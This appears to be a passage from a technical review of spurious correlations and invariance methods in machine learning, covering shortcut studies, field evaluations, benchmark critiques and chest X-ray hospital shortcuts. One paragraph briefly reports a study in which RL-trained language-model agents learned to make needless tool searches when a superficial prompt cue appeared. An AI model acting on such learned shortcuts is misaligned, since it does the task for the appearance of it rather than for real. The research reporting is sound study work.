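IIB is an invariance method that also limits how much information its features carry about the image. The selector, which is meant to remove falsely invariant features, improved IIB by 2.2 points when both cues were random but made it slightly worse when only the picture was random.

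The scores for pooled training are hard to explain. When only one cue was random, pooled training did little better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, even though the other cue should still have revealed the class. Both cues also weaken in the same environment, so their sum weakens too, and comparing the environments can show that it is spurious. The design therefore doesn't produce the clearest kind of false invariance, where one cue is active only in the first environment and another only in the second.

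### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that methods for reducing a predictor's reliance on one known cue often increase its reliance on others. They built UrbanCars, a dataset for telling urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also has a background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%. At test, all the combinations are equally common.

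The usual worst-group score mostly reflects the pictures where both cues mislead, so it can hide a trade-off between the two cues. Li and colleagues therefore measured separately how much accuracy falls when only the background misleads, when only the object misleads, and when both do.

They also found a cue that nobody had deliberately inserted. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. A standard network was right on only 48% of those validation cartons, compared with 76% of pictures across all classes. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every validation picture, the network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because it began to label other things as cartons. Larger models trained on far more pictures did better, but none ignored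 the watermark completely.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the trade-off with a linear model. If a cue agrees with the label with probability $\rho$, and the cues are independent given the label, the best classifier gives the cue a weight of

$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The classifier adds the weights of the cues that point to the right answer and subtracts the weights of the misleading cues, and it is right if the total is positive. Randomising a cue in all the training data, which is like training where its mechanism is inactive, reduces its weight to zero.

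Suppose the car itself and the object each indicate the right class 80% of the time, and the background 90%. The weights are then about 1.4 for the car and the object and 2.2 for the background. For a picture where only the background misleads, the total is $1.4 - 2.2 + 1.4 = 0.6$, so the classifier gets it right. If the developers randomise the object in training, it no longer offsets the background, so the total becomes $1.4 - 2.2 = -0.8$ and the classifier gets it wrong. But for a picture where both mislead, the total improves from $-2.2$ to $-0.8$. Alavi proves that in this model, randomising more cues never lowers the worst-group accuracy, although it can lower the accuracy for particular groups.

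Photographs of birds with two inserted cues, a background and a watermark, gave the same pattern:

| Cues randomised in training | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

The effect was stronger with more cues. Alavi added eight cues to pictures of cats and dogs and randomised four of them in training. This lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where the only misleading cues were some or all of the other four. Randomising some cues therefore did not protect the predictor against the others, and made it more dependent on them.

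In another simulation, Alavi randomised the cues in only half of the training examples. The classifier kept some weight on the cues, as the pooled predictor does in the running example. Alavi mixed the examples without environment labels, so the simulation doesn't test whether comparing environments would remove that weight.

Alavi also repeated the UrbanCars experiment with a method called JTT, which trains a second time with more weight on the examples it first got wrong. With JTT, misleading backgrounds no longer lowered accuracy, but misleading objects lowered it by 16.4 points. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 94.1%, from 20.0% for pooled training. This required editing each cue exactly, which was possible because the researchers had assembled the pictures from separate parts. With edits by an image generator, worst-group accuracy was 72.0%. Editing errors can lower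 accuracy substantially. In the bird experiment with a randomised background, changing the bird in 5% of the edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

It is less clear how several cues interact in larger models. *MiMu* (2025), a study of transformers with multiple shortcuts, reports that performance when a strong and a weak shortcut occur together falls between the performance with each alone. It suggests that the weak shortcut may reduce reliance on the strong one, but does not settle the question.

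### A cue that is active in only some environments

No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned a language model or trained a reward model (which scores answers to guide another model's training) with a cue that is informative in some labelled training environments and uninformative in others. One may exist, but recent work mostly varies something else.

The closest experiment is in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), where language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning made needless searches on maths problems when the prompt contained a superficial cue. The habit was strong when at least 80% of the training examples fitted the association, and it largely disappeared at 70% or below. Equal amounts of data from an environment with a perfect cue and one with a random cue would give 75%, which lies between these two levels. The experiment varied the overall share of fitting examples without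 dividing them into environments, so it doesn't show whether an agent would learn anything from the contrast between environments. A linear model trained on pooled data has no such threshold, and it isn't clear whether the agents' threshold holds for other cues or for longer training.

Other experiments keep the cue active throughout. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filters 4,038 restaurant reviews so that every positive one mentions the ambiance and no negative one does. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tunes vision-language models on many different spurious cues. This improved their accuracy on unseen cues but lowered it on ordinary images. Adding ordinary images to the training data recovered much of that loss but undid some of the improvement.

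An experiment on switching would need at least two inserted cues. For example, in a dataset of reviews with two equally common classes, each review could contain two inserted words, each indicating one of the classes. In environment A, the first word indicates the correct class 90% of the time and the second 50%. In environment B, the figures are swapped. The inactive cue is therefore still present in every review but carries no information about the class.

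This design would produce false invariance. When the two words point to the same class, that class is correct 90% of the time in both A and B. When they point to different classes, counting the words gives no information about the correct class. A predictor that uses only these counts would therefore have the same relation to the correct class in both environments. When the words agree, they would be right only 50% of the time if neither mechanism is active, and 98.8% if both are. The test sets should cover all four combinations of active and inactive mechanisms, with a reversed cue as a separate test.

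Adding a third training environment in which both words are random would show whether one such environment is enough to expose the false pattern, as the linear theory suggests. The researchers could also train on environments where each word is right 70% of the time in every environment, to separate the effect of switching from that of a weaker average cue. They should run every condition with both a frozen and a fine-tuned model, and choose the penalty without looking at the test sets. For a reward model, the inserted words could be stock phrases in the answers that people prefer, with each group of raters as an environment.

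## Evidence from data gathered in the field

In controlled experiments, researchers decide how often a cue agrees with the label and how that changes at test time. Nobody sets these for real hospitals, schools or states, where avoiding spurious features helps only if the mechanisms behind them switch off often enough. In a test on 16 real prediction tasks, avoiding them did not help.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

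Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used tables of data about people, with tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted the features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner:

| Group | Rule | Examples for predicting diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking, sex |
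| Arguably causal | All the causal features, plus those whose effect is only plausible or may run both ways | Obesity, diet, exercise |
| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, health insurance |

Researchers trained about 42,000 models, from tree ensembles to neural networks, on different sets of features and tested them in environments not used in training. For predicting diabetes, the environments were racial groups.

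In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments, up to the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used the strictly causal features came last. The all-feature models also lost no more accuracy between environments than the causal models did, and in seven tasks they lost significantly less.

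The anti-causal features are the most relevant to spurious mechanisms, because $Z$ in the running example is anti-causal. In the five tasks that had such features, they predicted no better on their own than always guessing the more common outcome, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. But adding them to the causal features raised accuracy there in all five. If the mechanisms behind them had switched off or reversed, adding them should usually have lowered accuracy.

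Methods designed to find stable predictors did not help. In the eight tasks with enough training environments to use them, neither IRM nor any of four related methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it. The PC algorithm identified causes in four of 14 tasks, and one of its "causes" of unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly an effect.

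Errors in classifying the features are unlikely to explain the result. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added other features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets beat using all the features. The exception was in predicting whether students answer a question correctly, where models did better in the new environment without the feature for the skill being tested. That skill clearly affects the answer, so the exception doesn't favour causal predictors either.

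### Two readings of the result

Machlanski and colleagues replied in 2025 by examining how much each feature's relation to the outcome had changed between environments. They chose three tasks in which the all-feature models had the largest lead: predicting income, public health insurance and voting. For many of the non-causal features, this relation had changed little or not at all, so they were still useful in the new environment. Some of the largest changes were in features Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as place of birth and race for income, or age for insurance.

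A cause whose effect changes between environments violates the main assumption behind causal prediction. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were wrongly classified or there were unrecorded common causes. A third possibility is that the effects differ from place to place. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which seem to have improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

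The two sides' simulations give similar results. In the reply's simulation, the causal predictor does better once the sign of the non-causal relation flips. Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that causal features do better only after a strong shift. They say that their results don't contradict the theory but show that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. So the two sides mainly disagree about how common strong shifts are outside simulations.

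The argument for using all features is that Nastl and Hardt tested what a developer could do in practice. Developers don't know the true graph, so they have to select features using expert opinion, published research and the training data. Every such selection was less accurate than using all the features. Machlanski and colleagues object that nobody checked whether the causal features were stable before using them, but that check needs at least two training environments, and only half of the tasks had enough data for this. We would also expect this result from the running example if the spurious mechanisms usually stay on, because the pooled predictor then has a lower average error than $C$.

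The causal predictors, however, had very little information to use. For two of the hospital tasks, only five of 7,491 features counted as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone, so their results there are weak evidence about whether causal relations are stable. Causal prediction is also meant to limit how badly a model performs in the worst case, and the 16 tasks may not include a severe change. If one deployment in 20 involved such a change and the tasks were independent draws, there would be a 44% chance that none of them included one.

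Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why pooled training often beats invariant predictors on realistic data. The training environments usually don't provide enough information to identify which features are invariant, and even when they do, those features may predict poorly in the environment where the model will be used. Better methods could help with the first problem, but the second would remain even if the analyst had the correct causal graph.

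### Do the benchmarks break any spurious association?

On image and text benchmarks, too, pooled training is often the most accurate method in new environments. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of these benchmarks cannot test robustness to spurious associations, because the associations largely persist in the new environments.

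To check a benchmark, one trains many different models on the same environments. Each model gets two scores, one on new cases from the training environments and one on an unseen environment. If the scores rise together across models, the benchmark shows "accuracy on the line". In the formal definition, there is a number $a$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that every model $f$ satisfies

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{train}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f))\big| \le \epsilon.$$

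$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches differences between accuracies near 0% or 100%. A positive $a$ means that models that are more accurate in the training environment are also more accurate in the new one.

Suppose the models in the running example are $(1-b)C + bZ$, with $b$ between 0 and 0.5, and the mechanism is active in training. As $b$ rises, the training error falls from 1 to 0.5. In a hospital without the mechanism, the error rises from 1 to 1.5, so the best model in training is the worst there. But if the mechanism only weakens to $s = 0.8$, the error in the new hospital falls from 1 to 0.62, and the models keep almost the same order. Accuracy on the line can therefore hold when the spurious association changes, as long as the change is too small to make relying on it a mistake.

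*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), an earlier workshop paper, shows that a benchmark is reliable if the non-causal associations reverse in the new environment or become weak enough relative to the noise. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed accuracy on the line. These datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

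*Spawrious* (2023) had criticized particular benchmarks on similar grounds. In a WILDS dataset of satellite images, for example, the mix of labels differs between African and other regions. The test images are several years newer than the training images, but they do not reverse this association between region and label.

Differences in the spurious signal help to reconcile the field data with the experiments on inserted cues. Zhou and colleagues point out that the signal is simple and changes strongly in coloured digits, or birds on water and land backgrounds, which favours methods that compare environments or groups. The changes in DomainBed are subtler and spread over many features. Experiments with cues inserted into medical data, reported in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), gave much the same result. Methods designed for new environments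 improved significantly on pooled training only when the inserted association was extreme and reversed at test. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the cue.

The critique shows that high scores on these benchmarks are poor evidence of robustness, but not that the benchmarks are unrepresentative. If spurious associations seldom break in real environments, they will seldom break in a benchmark made of real environments, and pooled training will be a sensible default for most uses. A developer who fears a rare but serious failure needs a benchmark in which these associations do break.

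Differences in general quality between models can also produce a positive correlation that hides a broken association. Suppose half the models use $C$ alone and half use $(C+Z)/2$, and that poor training adds 1 to the error of half the models in each group everywhere. In a hospital without the mechanism, every model that relies on $Z$ does worse than an equally well-trained model that doesn't. Yet the correlation between the two errors across all the models is +0.6. Comparing models of similar quality would reveal the problem.

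### Failures hidden by the average

A new environment contains many kinds of cases, and a spurious association may break for only some of them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such cases with a method called OODSelect. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each dataset and recorded which new examples each model classified correctly. OODSelect then looks for the set $s$ of $S$ new examples that solves

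$$\min_{s}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{train}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{new}}^{\,s}\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad |s| = S,$$

where the correlation is across models and $\text{acc}_{\text{new}}^{\,s}$ is accuracy on the chosen examples only. Separate models serve for choosing the examples and for measuring the final correlation. These are the largest sets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

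| Data | New environment | New examples | Largest set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | A fifth hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | Other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides | Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Tumour slides | Hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Objects in photographs | Another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
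| Wildlife photographs | Another camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in several styles | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation between models' performance in training and their performance at the new hospital was 0.86 over all the new images and −0.60 in the chosen 55,000. Models that did better in training therefore tended to do worse on most of the new hospital's images, but this was not visible in the average.

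Since OODSelect picks examples to get a negative correlation, finding one isn't surprising in itself, but the controls make the result more convincing. Random sets of examples gave strong positive correlations, and the examples that models most often got wrong gave correlations near zero, so the chosen sets aren't just the hardest cases. The chosen wildlife pictures tended to show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras, while the excluded ones resembled the training pictures, with animals centred and in daylight. Among the X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs.

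A researcher quoted in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* says the finding is that the best model could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. That claim is stronger than the table supports, because a correlation of −0.3 is only a tendency, with many exceptions.

Differences in labelling can also produce a negative correlation, even without a spurious feature. If two hospitals draw the line between a normal and an abnormal X-ray differently, a model that has learned the first hospital's convention more exactly will match the second hospital's labels less often on borderline cases, even if it uses only the lungs. Some evidence suggests that labels differ in this way. In *On the limits of cross-domain* (2020), a network trained on NIH images scored an AUC of 0.73 on NIH images for both pneumonia and infiltration (a vaguer term for cloudy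 areas). On Spanish images it scored 0.83 for pneumonia and 0.60 for infiltration. A network is unlikely to get better at recognising pneumonia in an unfamiliar country, so the change may reflect the different labelling methods used by the compilers of such datasets.

### Adding a second hospital

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found that combining data from two places can create a spurious association that neither place had on its own, even though collecting data from more places is the usual advice for making predictors more reliable. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with between 100,000 and 243,000 images, and nine yes-or-no labels. Choosing one collection as the base and another as the addition gives 12 ordered pairs, which makes 108 comparisons across the nine labels.

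In each comparison, Compton and colleagues trained one network on the base hospital and one on both hospitals, and tested them on new patients from both. They divided the test patients into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and scored each network by its accuracy on the worst group. Adding the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), although it made the training data more like the test data. When they kept the total number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%.

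Zech and colleagues found that networks can use the hospital an image came from as a shortcut for detecting disease. Fluid in the lungs (oedema) appears in 26.0% of the images in one collection and 1.2% in another, so when the two are combined, an image from the first has about 28 times the odds of showing it. A network given only an 8 by 8 pixel square from the centre of an image identified which of four collections it came from 73% of the time. Networks trained only to detect disease also encoded the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals they had never seen.

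If a network uses the hospital as a shortcut, it should become more accurate for sick patients at the hospital with more disease and for healthy patients at the other hospital, and less accurate for everyone else. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases where the score fell. The score usually fell further when the added hospital had less of the disease.

Networks rarely predict diseases they rarely see, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the decline. This made worst-group accuracy very low for some diseases, with a median of 0.16 for pneumonia. Adding a hospital where the disease is even rarer lowers accuracy for sick patients everywhere, whether or not the network can recognise the hospital. This doesn't easily explain the 37 cases, since predicting disease less often should help healthy patients at both hospitals. But it means the 43% is not a clean measure of how often networks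 learn the shortcut.

Compton and colleagues also removed the association by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the disease rates matched. This improved the score in 45 of the 47 cases, but only 33 of those did better than the network trained on one hospital. Where adding a hospital had already helped, balancing the data lowered the score in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded images. We also can't tell from the improvements which of the two explanations is right, because discarding healthy patients makes disease more common in the training data overall.

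Invariance methods would have particular trouble with this shortcut. A mark that appears on every image from a hospital doesn't distinguish that hospital's ill patients from its healthy ones, but across hospitals it identifies the environment, so a predictor can use it to apply the right disease rate in each. This predictor is optimal in every training hospital and therefore satisfies IRM's constraint. The theorems on invariant sets exclude this case by assuming that features cover the same range in every environment, an assumption that a hospital-specific mark violates.

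Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues later used all four of these X-ray collections and a fifth, and found that strong average performance at a new hospital can coexist with failures on most of its patients. But they did not repeat the comparison between one training hospital and two, so their result neither confirms nor revises the 43%.

### Identifying the mechanism

Field data, unlike simulations, can measure how often and how strongly associations change in practice. For example, they can show that oedema is 21 times as common in one collection as in another, or that most non-causal features of income barely change between states.

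Field results are weak evidence about which mechanism was on. When an association disappears at a new hospital, the staff there may not follow the routine that produced it, an unrecorded common cause may be rarer, or the hospital may label or select its patients differently. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and nobody knows the true graph for the 16 tasks, the X-rays, the trauma survivors or the census incomes. For the same reason, the success of predictors that use all features can't show that every spurious mechanism stayed on. A few may have switched off while the gains from the rest outweighed the loss.

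More informative evidence could come from changes whose date and nature are known. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical cases where earlier research indicates causal methods might help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change of record-keeping software.

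The software change is easier to interpret than the pandemic. A pandemic alters who comes to hospital, how ill they are and what staff do in the same few weeks, so it switches many mechanisms at once. New software mainly changes how staff record things and leaves patients' health much as it was. If some hospitals in a group adopted it a year before the others, the late adopters would also show how much the associations were drifting without it.
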